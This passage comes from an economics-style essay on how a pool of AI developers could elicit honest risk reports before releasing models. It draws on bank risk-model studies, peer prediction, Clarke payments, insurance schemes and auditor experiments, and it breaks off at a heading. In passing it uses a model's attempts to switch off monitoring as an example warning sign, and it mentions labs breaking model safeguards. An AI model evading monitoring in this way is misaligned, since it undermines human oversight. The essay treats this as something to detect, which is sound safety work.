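A pool should pay all its scores on the same date, even if the laboratory succeeds on the first day, so that impatience doesn't distort the forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that awards reputation points soon after it knows the answer. When an event had a scheduled date, such as an election, forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated, and events rated at 25% happened 23.2% of the time. When an event could happen at any moment before a deadline, and so bring an early score, events rated at 25% happened only 17.1% of the time. Hoga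 and Lehmann attribute the difference to impatience, since a forecaster who wants her points soon does better by overstating the chance of an early event. The pattern remained when they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster with herself.

Scoring also gives A a financial interest in the result. Even after an honest forecast of 40%, A owes $1bn more if the laboratory succeeds than if it fails. That is welcome if it leads A to fix the flaw, but A could save the same money by giving the laboratory a slow connection or a misleading manual. If forecasts are scored against incident counts, A could save money by failing to record incidents. So somebody other than the developer has to run the test and count the incidents.

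Most of the risk judgements the developers have published cannot be scored. The overall judgement in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, for example, had no number or date. A risk report could easily include ten dated forecasts of test results and incidents alongside such a judgement.

The pool would still face the earlier problem of members who accept a test result but disagree about the risk it implies. Suppose A believes that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the laboratory succeeds and 1% if it fails. If A claims 1.5% instead of 5%, the pool will release the model whatever the laboratory finds, because both figures are below its 2% threshold. The pool cannot use the test result to score that claim, and A stands to gain $4bn from it if the true risk is 5%.

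## Comparing developers' reports with one another

When no outcome will settle a developer's claim in time, a pool can still compare it with other developers' estimates of the same risk. In the last example, A claimed that the risk of catastrophe would be 1.5% if an outside laboratory broke its model's safeguards, although it believed 5%. If B and C both put that figure near 5%, A would need to explain the difference. Economists have used this kind of comparison to expose shading by banks.

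### How comparison exposed banks' low estimates

The international Basel II rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much equity they must hold against their loans. (Equity is money from shareholders, which can absorb losses.) The main input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A bank that reports higher probabilities must hold more equity, which is expensive, so a bank short of equity is tempted to report lower ones.

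*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied syndicated loans. Several banks share each of these loans, so they all have to estimate the same borrower's chance of default. Using data on 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013, the paper compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

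Banks with less equity tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's main equity ratio was one percentage point lower, its reported default probabilities were about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is about a tenth of the median probability of 0.7%.

Sincere optimism could explain some of this, since a bank that worries less about risk may hold less equity and also expect fewer defaults. But the pattern also held within individual banks over time, and it was stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know little. Banks with little equity also charged interest rates that their risk estimates explained less well, which suggests that they knew things about their borrowers that they left out of their reports.

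Disagreement between developers' reports does not by itself prove that any developer deliberately skewed its report. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large US banks' risk estimates for the same loans differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives.

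A median is also a poor benchmark if all the banks' estimates are biased in the same direction. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a better one in Germany, where supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's risk estimates therefore determined its equity requirement for some loans but not for others. When different banks assessed the same firm in the same year, the estimates that determined equity requirements were 22–29% lower than those that did not.

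Later defaults showed that the estimates that counted toward capital requirements were too low. Among the 45 banks that used their own models, these estimates averaged 1.8% between 2008 and 2012, but 2.1–3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. The estimates that did not count averaged 2.6%, and 1.9–2.6% of those loans defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates where their estimates counted, they would have needed €34.7bn more equity, an increase of 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer.

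The banks' estimates were furthest off for loans made after a portfolio moved to the new rules, so the banks had not simply lowered their old estimates. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives affected how well the models worked. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova similarly found that banks with low equity choose less conservative modelling methods. An AI developer could likewise lower its estimate through a series of defensible technical choices, without anyone changing the final number directly.

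*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' reports with their later losses. Each bank reported a daily trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. Across 16 banks and 497 quarterly observations, losses exceeded the reported figure an average of 0.54 times a quarter. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. This effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed reliable reports.

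Begley and colleagues also found a weakness in the penalties. Regulators treat a bank more strictly once its losses have exceeded its reported figure five times in a year. In the next quarter, banks just over that threshold had losses above their figures almost five times as often as banks just under it. The banks over the threshold had already incurred much of the penalty, so they had less to lose from another low report.

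### What a similar test of AI developers would need

A pool could copy the method of the syndicated-loan study only if several developers rated the same version of a model on the same question. The question would need to ask for the chance of a precisely defined event by a set date, such as the model contributing to more than a stated number of deaths within a year of release. The developers would also need similar access to the model and would have to submit sealed estimates.

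Comparing developers' reports on a single model would reveal little. In the earlier example with three developers, A's false report of 2% fell halfway between the honest estimates from B and C.

A developer's estimates are stronger evidence of misreporting if they differ from the group's in the same direction over many models. Suppose honest estimates typically differ from the group's median by a factor of three, and one developer always reports half of what it believes. By a standard approximation, the pool would need about 27 models to detect this with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it. A pool that assesses 20 models a year would need more than a year to reach that number, whereas Plosser and Santos had data on thousands of loans.

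A pool could check for a bias that all its members share by borrowing the German design and asking for estimates that don't affect any decision. For example, each developer could also rate models that their owners have already withdrawn. If developers rate these as riskier than similar models awaiting release, the pending decisions are probably affecting their reports. However, a developer that expects this comparison can understate the risk in both sets of estimates.

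### Paying developers to predict one another's reports

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a way to reward honest reports when there is no outcome to check them against. In this method, called *peer prediction*, each member reports what it observed. The pool uses that report to forecast what another member will report, then applies a proper scoring rule to compare the forecast with the other member's actual report. The pool can therefore score members without waiting for a catastrophe.

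Paying members to agree can give them a reason to misreport. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, 65% of people who try a product have a good experience. Someone who has a bad one still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next person's will be good. If she earned money for matching the next report, she would say that hers was good too. Under peer prediction, the pool converts her report into a forecast of the next one and scores that forecast. If she says "bad", the forecast gives a 54% chance that the next report will be good, and if she says "good", it gives 71%. Since she believes 54%, she expects a better score from saying "bad".

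Suppose two developers test the same model for a warning sign, such as attempts to switch off monitoring. If one developer sees the sign, there is a 70% chance that the other does too. If one doesn't see it, there is a 20% chance that the other does. The pool treats a report of "high" risk as a 70% forecast that the other developer will report "high", and a report of "low" as a 20% forecast. It penalizes each developer by the squared error of its forecast.

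| What the developer sees and reports | Expected loss if the other is honest | Loss if the other always says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the sign, says "high" | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Sees the sign, says "low" | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Sees no sign, says "low" | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Sees no sign, says "high" | 0.41 | 0.49 |

A developer does better to report honestly if the other does. Miller and colleagues point out that the pool can multiply the payments until they outweigh a conflict of interest. A false "low" adds 0.25 to the expected loss, so a stake of $24bn would offset the $6bn that A gains by turning a hold into a release. That stake is huge, but it is 1/2,500 of the $60 trillion needed to score A's forecast of catastrophe directly.

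The last column of the table shows the method's main weakness. Developers in this example see the sign 40% of the time, so if all of them are honest, each loses 0.18 on average. If they all say "low" whatever they see, each loses only 0.04. With a stake of $24bn, reporting "low" together saves each developer about $3.4bn per assessment, and they also get their releases. Raising the stake makes agreeing to do this more profitable.

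Under this scheme, a developer also loses more if it breaks the agreement. If it sees the sign and says "high" when the others always say "low", it loses 0.49 instead of 0.04. At the same stake, telling the truth would cost it an extra $10.8bn.

Miller and colleagues suggest several defences. The pool can charge each member the amount of another member's score, which works with as few as three members. The group then cannot make money by colluding, but its members would still get their releases, and a lone honest developer would still lose $10.8bn. The pool can also choose at random which reports to compare, after all of them are in. This makes it harder for two members to collude at the expense of the rest, but makes no difference when everyone gives the same answer. The most useful suggestion is to look for suspicious patterns and then bring in an outside expert, which requires someone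 who can judge the model independently.

### Attempts to make a shared lie unprofitable

The original method also requires the pool to know figures like the 0.7 and 0.2 above, which show how members' observations are related. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes relaxing this requirement by asking many similar questions or by asking members what others are likely to report.

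In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh took the first approach for questions with two possible answers. A member gains when its answer matches another member's answer to the same question, and loses when its answer to one question matches the other member's answer to a different question. Members who always say "low" match both times, so they score zero. In the warning-sign example, honest members would match 76% of the time on the same question and 52% on different ones, for an average score of 0.24. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. In their version, no equilibrium scores higher than the honest one, and honesty scores strictly higher than answering without looking at the evidence.

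According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), this version needs only two members and two questions if the pool knows which answers tend to go together. But it cannot distinguish between two answers that tend to occur with the same set of other answers. Suppose developers can answer "low", "medium" or "high", and both "medium" and "high" tend to occur when another developer answers "medium" or "high". A developer that sees a high risk then loses nothing by reporting a medium one.

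Real evidence also rarely falls into two or three distinct categories. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) argue in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* that people usually observe something more detailed and then choose a cutoff between one answer and another. A developer that sees a model behave oddly in 3% of tests has to decide whether that counts as a warning sign, and it can set the cutoff to suit its interests.

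The guarantees assume that members treat all the questions alike, which AI developers have no reason to do. They could answer honestly about 19 routine models and agree to say "low" about the one that matters most. If they all saw a warning sign in that model, this agreement would guarantee that their answers matched, while honest members who see a sign expect to match only 70% of the time. The comparison with the other questions would barely change.

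Developers could also all repeat the result of a public test and ignore their own evidence. If the test flagged 40% of models, their reports would always match on the same question and would match 52% of the time on different questions. Their average score would be 0.48, twice what honest members get. They might not think of this as collusion, since relying on a well-known test is normal practice.

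Comparing reports with one another works better for tasks such as labelling data than for assessing AI risk. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) applies the mechanism to machine learning, where participants each hold a noisy observation of the correct label. There are usually many labels to report, and nobody has billions of dollars at stake on any one of them.

Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* instead asks each person to answer a single question and predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits it as the first mechanism of this kind that needs no such prior knowledge.

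Suppose 100 testers examine a model and 60 of them see the warning sign. Using the probabilities above, those 60 each predict that 70% of testers will say "high", and the other 40 predict 20%, so the average prediction is 50%. In fact 60% say "high", which makes that answer more common than expected and earns it a bonus. (Prelec's formula uses logarithms and a different kind of average, but it also favours "high" here.)

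The method requires a large group. In a pool of five, one developer's answer changes the result by 20 percentage points. Members can still agree to say "low" and to predict that everyone else will, which makes all their predictions perfect.

Ezra Karger and co-authors designed *reciprocal scoring* for questions whose answers will come too late to be useful, or never. They divide forecasters into separate groups and reward each forecaster for predicting another group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, her best guess at its median is close to her best estimate of the truth. The pool could therefore ask what would happen if it released a model, and score the forecasts even if it held the model back.

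Reciprocal scoring still rewards a forecaster for predicting other people's mistakes. If A believes the risk is 3% but expects B and C to report 1%, its best report is 1%. The method is better suited to two groups of outside forecasters who have no stake in the release and cannot talk to each other. Even these groups may share a blind spot that can't be detected from their scores.

### What people did when researchers tried it

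In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction with about 2,000 online workers. In each round, the players in a small group each received a sweet from the same house, either M&M's or gummy bears, and told a clown which kind they had. They knew how common each sweet was at each type of house. They could not talk to one another but could see a summary of earlier claims.

In the first version, each player could expect $0.91 a round if everyone was honest and would get $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. By the end of 20 rounds, about 46% of the three-player groups had settled on M&M's and about 5% on the truth. When both false agreements paid the same, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears.

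Gao and colleagues then tried to remove the temptation to make unanimous claims by putting players in groups of four and cutting the payment for such claims to $0.15, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. Fewer than 2% of groups settled on a unanimous claim, but none settled on the truth either. When players instead played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds told the truth in every round.

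Flat payments would not make AI developers as honest as the players who received them, because those players had nothing to gain from a false report. But the experiment is good reason to worry about collusion in a pool. Strangers who could not communicate found a profitable but uninformative answer within 20 rounds, and developers' staff can phone one another.

The Bayesian truth serum did better in a test that Gao and colleagues describe. In 2012, John and co-authors surveyed psychologists anonymously about questionable research practices, and those who answered under the truth serum admitted to more of them. The respondents had little opportunity to agree on an answer, and none needed the others' cooperation to sell a product.

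### Using comparison among three to six rivals

Payment by comparison poorly suits the pools that AI developers were planning in 2026. The three founders of the Standards Authority would know whose reports the pool might compare with theirs. They would also assess few models and could easily agree on their answers.

Shared methods create problems even without collusion, because developers that use the same tests and hire from one another can often guess what the others will report. Miller and colleagues warn that a rater who has separate information about how her peers will respond may report what they are likely to think instead of what she saw. Plosser and Santos raise the same concern about formal comparisons between banks, which could lead each bank to report what it expects the others to believe.

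The scheme would penalize the developer with the best evidence most. Suppose A builds a new test and finds a warning sign that its rivals' tests cannot detect. The chance that a rival reports "high" is still only 0.2, so A expects to lose 0.41 by reporting the sign and 0.16 by staying quiet. With the $24bn stake, reporting would cost A $6bn more than staying quiet. The scheme would therefore discourage reports of dangers that only one member has found, which are the reports a pool most needs.

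A pool can solve much of this problem by comparing developers with an outside laboratory that has no interest in the result. Suppose the laboratory is honest and sees the sign as often as an honest developer would, while every other developer always reports "low". Ignoring the value of a release, a developer that sees the sign does better by reporting it only if the pool compares that developer with the laboratory at least 64% of the time. At that rate, the pool is mostly paying developers to predict the laboratory's findings and has little reason to keep comparing them with rivals.

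Unpaid comparisons are more useful. The pool can collect sealed estimates from every member, keep them confidential, and look for a developer whose estimates are regularly lower for its own models than for its rivals'. It can then ask that developer for its test records and reasoning. It should ask the same of a developer whose estimates are unusually high, since that developer may have found something the others missed.

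## Charging developers when their reports change a release decision

The Clarke pivot payment charges a developer for the loss its report causes the other members, whether or not the report is accurate, whereas scoring rules and comparisons reward accuracy. Clarke (1971) devised it in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* for deciding how much of a shared good to buy when everyone has a reason to hide what the good is worth to them. Tideman and Tullock (1976) explained in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* how to use it to choose between two options, such as release and hold.

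### How the charge works

Each member states how much money a release is worth to it compared with a hold, using a negative figure if it prefers a hold. The pool adds up the figures and releases the model if the total is above zero. It then checks whether the decision would have been different without each member's figure. If so, that member pays the net loss the change causes the others. Otherwise, it pays nothing.

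Suppose for now that the three developers from the earlier example agree that the risk is 3%. Release is worth $6bn to A, −$3bn to B and −$2bn to C. The total is $1bn, so the pool releases the model. Without A, the total would be −$5bn and the pool would not release it, so A pays $5bn and keeps $1bn of its gain. B and C pay nothing because neither changed the decision.

A can't reduce this charge by exaggerating. If it claims that release is worth $20bn, it still pays $5bn, because the charge depends only on the figures from B and C. If it claims less than $5bn, the pool holds back the model and A loses the $1bn it would have kept.

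If release were worth only $4bn to A, the total would be −$1bn and the pool would hold the release. Without B's report the total would be $2bn, so B pays $2bn. Without C's report it would be $1bn, so C pays $1bn. A could still get the release by claiming it was worth $6bn, but A would then pay $5bn for a release worth $4bn to it.

The procedure also works with more than two options. Suppose a limited release to vetted customers is worth $4.5bn to A and −$1bn each to B and C. The pool chooses it because its total value is $2.5bn, compared with $1bn for a full release. A pays $2bn, the amount by which B and C together would have been better off with a hold. B pays $0.5bn, the amount by which A and C together would have been better off with a full release.

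*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) gives the general rule. Let c be the option the pool chooses, d the option it would have chosen without a particular member, and O(x) the total value the other members put on option x. The member pays O(d) − O(c).

Honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that no other report can leave a member better off, whatever the other members say. If option x is really worth v(x) to the member, the member ends up with v(c) + O(c) − O(d). Its report can't affect O(d), so it wants the pool to choose the option with the largest v(x) + O(x). The pool chooses that option if the member reports v honestly.

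The proof still holds if the pool replaces O(d) with any other amount that the member's report can't affect. All these rules belong to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) family, as does the sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) describes a version that replaces O(d) with the others' average result across the reports the member was likely to make. If A's value is equally likely to be $6bn or $4bn, the pool charges A $2.5bn for a release and pays it $2.5bn for a hold. The difference is still $5bn, so A's incentives don't change, and its payments average zero. But, like the earlier compensation scheme, this version rewards developers for building dangerous models.

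### When only the owner knows the risk

The proof assumes that each member knows what a release is worth to it. In practice, what a release is worth to B depends on how dangerous A's model is, and A knows more about that than B does. These are *interdependent values*, and the proof no longer works because A's report now affects the figures for B and C as well as A's own.

If only A knows the risk, the pool has to calculate the other members' losses from A's report. The table shows what happens when the true risk is 3%.

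| Risk A reports | Value computed for B | Value computed for C | A's charge | What A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$3bn | −$2bn | $5bn | $1bn |
| 2% | −$2bn | −$1.5bn | $3.5bn | $2.5bn |
| 1% | −$1bn | −$1bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| 0% | nothing | −$0.5bn | $0.5bn | $5.5bn |

Here the lie saves A money without changing the decision. But if the true risk were 5%, the honest total would be −$4bn and the pool should not release, yet A could report zero risk, pay a $0.5bn charge and still gain $3.5bn. A would profit from this lie at any risk up to 8.5%. The charge has almost no effect, since without it A would want a release at risks up to 9%.

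The pool can fix this if the risk is the only thing A knows that the others don't. The three developers together break even at a risk of 3.4%, where release is worth $5.6bn to A and costs B and C a total of $5.6bn. The pool can therefore charge A a fixed $5.6bn to release, whatever risk it reports. At a risk of 3%, A would pay and still gain $0.4bn, and at 3.5% it would refuse.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998) prove in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that suitable charges exist when each member's private information is a single number, provided that whatever makes an option worse for the group also makes it worse for that member. AI models may not meet this condition. Suppose each extra percentage point of risk added $1bn to A's expected loss but came with enough extra capability to add $2bn to its sales. A would then gain most from releasing its most dangerous models, so if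 it would pay a given charge to release a safe model, it would also pay that charge to release a dangerous one.

Charges fail more generally when A has two private facts, such as its profit and the risk. With a profit of $9bn and a risk of 3%, release is worth $6bn to A and $1bn to the three developers together, so the pool should release. With a profit of $11bn and a risk of 4.5%, release is worth $6.5bn to A, but the three together lose $0.75bn, so the pool should hold. Release is worth more to A in the second case, so A would accept any charge there that it would accept in the first.

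Jehiel and Moldovanu extend Eric Maskin's 1992 argument about auctions to prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. When a member's private information has more than one part and is statistically independent of what the others know, no payments based on reports can reliably produce both honest reports and the best decision. The exceptions are cases where the member's information doesn't matter to the others, where it affects everyone equally, or where the figures happen to match exactly. Unlimited outside money wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't assume that the payments balance.

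These charges can't make a developer reveal information that doesn't change what it would pay for a release. For example, they can't make A reveal that criminals could use its model against B's customers if A would lose nothing as a result.

### Two ways around the impossibility

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, drop the assumption that members' information is independent and study auctions in which bidders know things about each other that the seller doesn't. Under some conditions, the seller can use that knowledge to earn as much on average as if he knew what every bidder was willing to pay. Danau and Vinella describe contracts of this kind as using a lottery tied to a later signal correlated with the agent's private information.

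For a pool, the lottery could be a bet on what an outside laboratory finds. Assume the laboratory has a 20% chance of finding a warning sign if A has found none, and a higher chance if A is hiding one. By reporting "no sign", A accepts a bet that costs it nothing on average if it is honest. The table shows how large the bet must be to deter a lie that would gain A $6bn.

| Chance the laboratory finds the sign if A is hiding one | A receives if the laboratory finds nothing | A owes if the laboratory finds the sign |
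|---|---|---|
| 70% | $2.4bn | $9.6bn |
| 25% | $24bn | $96bn |
| 21% | $120bn | $480bn |

Jehiel and Moldovanu object that the payments can grow without limit as the correlation weakens. The method also assumes that A can pay, that it doesn't mind a one in five chance of losing billions after an honest report, and that the pool knows the probabilities. If rivals rather than a laboratory supplied the signal, they could collude, as they could under peer prediction.

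Claudio Mezzetti's solution is to make the decision first and settle the payments after members have seen how it turned out for them. A's charge for a release would then depend on the losses B and C actually suffer. Without a catastrophe, A would owe $0.5bn for C's lost sales. After a catastrophe, it would owe $150.5bn. At a 3% risk, the average charge is $5bn, the same as the original charge, but A can no longer reduce it by reporting a lower risk. A's profit doesn't have to be public either.

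But B and C have to report their own losses, and the basic design gives them no reason to be accurate, because those reports affect only what A pays. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* calls this a major weakness and proposes a change that makes honest reporting strictly better than misreporting at the second stage. The change doesn't solve the earlier problem of collecting a payment after a catastrophe.

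### People outside the pool

The $1bn total for the three developers leaves out the public's expected loss of $30bn. Including that loss makes the total −$29bn, and adding the $16.5bn that customers would gain raises it to −$12.5bn, so the model's release should still be delayed. The charge makes A pay for the harm it does to B and C, but not for the much larger harm it does to everyone else.

The charge also makes A pay for the $0.5bn of sales that C loses. Companies don't normally pay for taking customers from a rival, because customers benefit from a better product. A pool that counts only its members' interests would penalize competition and ignore most of the danger, which falls on people outside the pool.

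A government agency could submit a figure for the public. If that figure were −$13.5bn, after counting customers' gains, the decision would change to a hold. Under the rules, the agency would then owe $1bn, the net gain the developers lost, so taxpayers would pay to avoid being put in danger. In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell objects to this feature of Clarke's rule, arguing that nobody should pay if nothing is produced. His alternative is for large populations under a government that can tax them, so it wouldn't suit a pool of three companies.

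When the pool releases the model, B bears an expected loss of $3bn and receives none of the $5bn that A pays. Tideman and Tullock explain that compensating people who lose would encourage them to exaggerate their losses. They also note that, without constitutional limits, voters could use the procedure to tear down somebody's house for a park. Many people would similarly object to a group of companies outbidding them for the right to put them at risk.

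A would not join voluntarily either, because outside the pool it could release the model and keep $6bn instead of $1bn. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that members never lose by taking part in a Clarke mechanism if no option has a negative value for anyone. That result does not apply here, because B and C both put a negative value on release. A pool that used these charges would need a law making membership compulsory.

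### Where the money goes

The $5bn has to leave the pool. If B and C split it, B could gain by overstating its loss as $3.9bn. The total would still be slightly above zero, but A's charge would rise to $5.9bn and B's share from $2.5bn to $2.95bn. Tideman and Tullock therefore say that the money must be wasted or given to people who didn't vote. It shouldn't fund the pool's staff, who would then benefit from close decisions.

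This hardly matters in a large group. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if all US citizens voted this way on the federal budget, the charges would total about $2,000. But with three developers, A pays $5bn to settle a decision worth $1bn to the group. *Partial equilibrium approach to the free rider problem* shows that if the money is shared equally, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, though people's best reports get closer to the truth as the group grows. A pool can return some of the money if each member's rebate doesn't depend on its own report, as in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025).

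### Collusion

Two developers can avoid the charge by coordinating their reports. If B alone overstates its loss as $7bn, it turns the release into a hold, but pays $4bn to avoid a loss of $3bn. If B and C both claim a loss of $7bn, the total is −$8bn. Removing either report would leave the total at −$1bn, which is still a hold, so neither report changes the decision and neither developer pays. Two developers that both wanted a release could do the same by overstating its value.

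Tideman and Tullock acknowledge that coalitions can exploit the procedure, but they suspect it is harder to exploit than most voting methods. That is plausible for a town of thousands, but three companies could easily coordinate their reports. Clarke also noted that the surplus money gives participants a reason to make side arrangements.

### Losses that no company could pay

A charge based on actual losses doesn't require a risk estimate, but after a catastrophe A would owe other developers and the public $1,150bn, far more than it could pay. If the risk were 3%, a charge paid before release would be $34.5bn, which a large company might conceivably raise. But calculating that charge requires the risk estimate that A has a reason to understate.

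A nuclear accident can also cause losses too large for any operator to cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the Price–Anderson Act splits the cost of a US reactor accident. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500m, the industry jointly covers about $13bn more, and the government covers the rest. The paper proposes a similar structure for AI. In the three-developer example, the private layers would cover just over 1% of the outside losses, and the public would bear the rest.

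Insurance premiums can make a developer pay for risk in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that they can do so only for harms for which the developer is legally liable.

Money may also be the wrong measure. A company's loss from human extinction can't exceed its value, so A enters $100bn. A person who wouldn't accept any sum of money for a risk of extinction would have to enter an infinite loss, and the pool would never release a model with any risk at all. The pool therefore has to choose a finite figure for the public, and its decisions depend heavily on that choice. Raising the figure from $1,000bn to $10,000bn lowers the break-even risk from 2% to about 0.24%. Future generations would bear part of the loss but can't submit a figure. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a rich developer has more influence than a poor one that cares just as much.

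### Trials of the mechanism

*An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (Tideman, 1983) reports on groups of 10 to 60 people who used the procedure for real decisions. The groups found it slow but not otherwise difficult. Its results differed from those of majority rule in about a tenth of cases. These differences increased the net benefit of the decisions by 2.25%, while the charges came to 3.04% of that benefit. Many users liked being able to express how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

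Laboratory results were worse. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) found that dishonest figures did much more damage than they had expected and couldn't explain why. They concluded that the mechanism didn't deserve further practical consideration. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggest that participants struggle to see why they should be honest because, although honesty is never worse than another report, some other reports do just as well in any given situation. A, for instance, pays the same whether it says $6bn or $20bn. In both experiments, participants gave their true value less than half the time. Healy compared several mechanisms and found that half of all decisions were honest under a version of this one where the group chose an amount instead of voting yes or no.

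An AI company could hire economists to explain the rule, so confusion would be less of a problem than it was for these participants, but those economists could also explain how to collude with other developers.

Lalley and Weyl write in *Quadratic Voting* that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested his exact scheme was usually impractical. They favour quadratic voting, in which people pay the square of the number of votes they buy. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace this method to Vickrey's and Clarke's ideas. Quadratic voting is meant for large electorates rather than a group of three companies.

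### Charging developers for the risk they impose

Nobody appears to have used Clarke payments to decide whether to release an AI model. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) argues in general terms for using such mechanisms in AI governance. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* proposes using VCG payments to charge AI agents for the harm their actions cause other agents.

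The closest proposal for developers is in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024). Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the damage from a disaster. The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who would be paid according to the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method meant to encourage honesty. The fees would help fund safety research.

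Trout recognises that a developer would want to understate the risk to lower its fee. He suggests paying much more for honest answers, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Under the second option, C's answers would still affect A's fee, which tempts C to overstate the risk. As a safeguard, Trout would make sure that the vast majority of respondents are independent experts. He would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Because the truth serum is weak against collusion, these precautions protect the estimate more than the serum does.

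Trout also explains why the fee has to depend on the risk. Nuclear operators used to pay the US government a fee based only on a plant's maximum power output, so they couldn't lower it by running the plant more safely. A flat charge on computing power would have the same defect.

A pool or regulator could keep this part of the idea without asking developers to value a release. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, and the developer would pay for the expected harm to everyone else. If they put the risk of A's model at 1.5%, A would owe $17.25bn. Suppose a new safeguard would cost A $2bn and cut the risk to 1%. It would reduce A's own expected losses by only $0.5bn, so A wouldn't buy it without the charge. The safeguard would also reduce the charge by $5.75bn, which would make it worth buying.

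The full charge would also stop some worthwhile releases, because much of the benefit goes to customers rather than to A. A would release only at risks below 0.72%, although society breaks even at 2%. Charging a third of the expected harm would raise A's limit to about 1.9% and still make the safeguard worth buying.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others without paying for them. They warn that its probability and expected harm are inherently speculative, that companies may move to places with lower taxes, and that some may treat a tax as a fee to pay instead of a reason to change. The last concern is a reason to keep a fixed limit on risk alongside the charge, so that no developer can buy permission for a very dangerous release.

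They also argue that when harm is hard to reverse, it is important to charge close to the activity that causes it. Trout's fee on training runs does this, but assessors know less about a model before training than after. A pool could collect part of the charge before training and adjust it once test results arrive. The earlier rule that a missing result counts as the worst possible one should also apply to the charge.

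## Auditing what developers disclose

Like most of the other remedies, charging a developer for expected harm relies on outsiders to estimate the risk or check the evidence. These assessors can also slant their findings, especially if the developer decides whether to invite them back. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution control. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

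### How plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring a yearly environmental audit from plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution, and send a report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

The rules were strict on paper. If a plant submitted no audit, the authorities could close it and cut off its water and electricity. They could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

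But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Even the average price was below the cost of taking proper readings at most plants, so some auditors were presumably making up numbers. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

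The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to submit this kind of audit. Half of them, chosen at random, came under a new arrangement with four parts:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated some of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a re-check but not when one would happen.
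- From the second year, an auditor's pay depended partly on how well its readings matched the re-checks.

The agency also made surprise visits to a sample of the plants under the old system and found that 29% of audits there falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were only just below it, where they would attract less attention than a spotless result. Under the new arrangement, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

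The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Suppose the honest estimate of developer A's risk is 3% and the pool's threshold is 2%. An assessor who wanted to please A would report something like 1.9%, not 0.1%, so many assessments just below the threshold should raise suspicion.

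### Which parts of the new arrangement mattered

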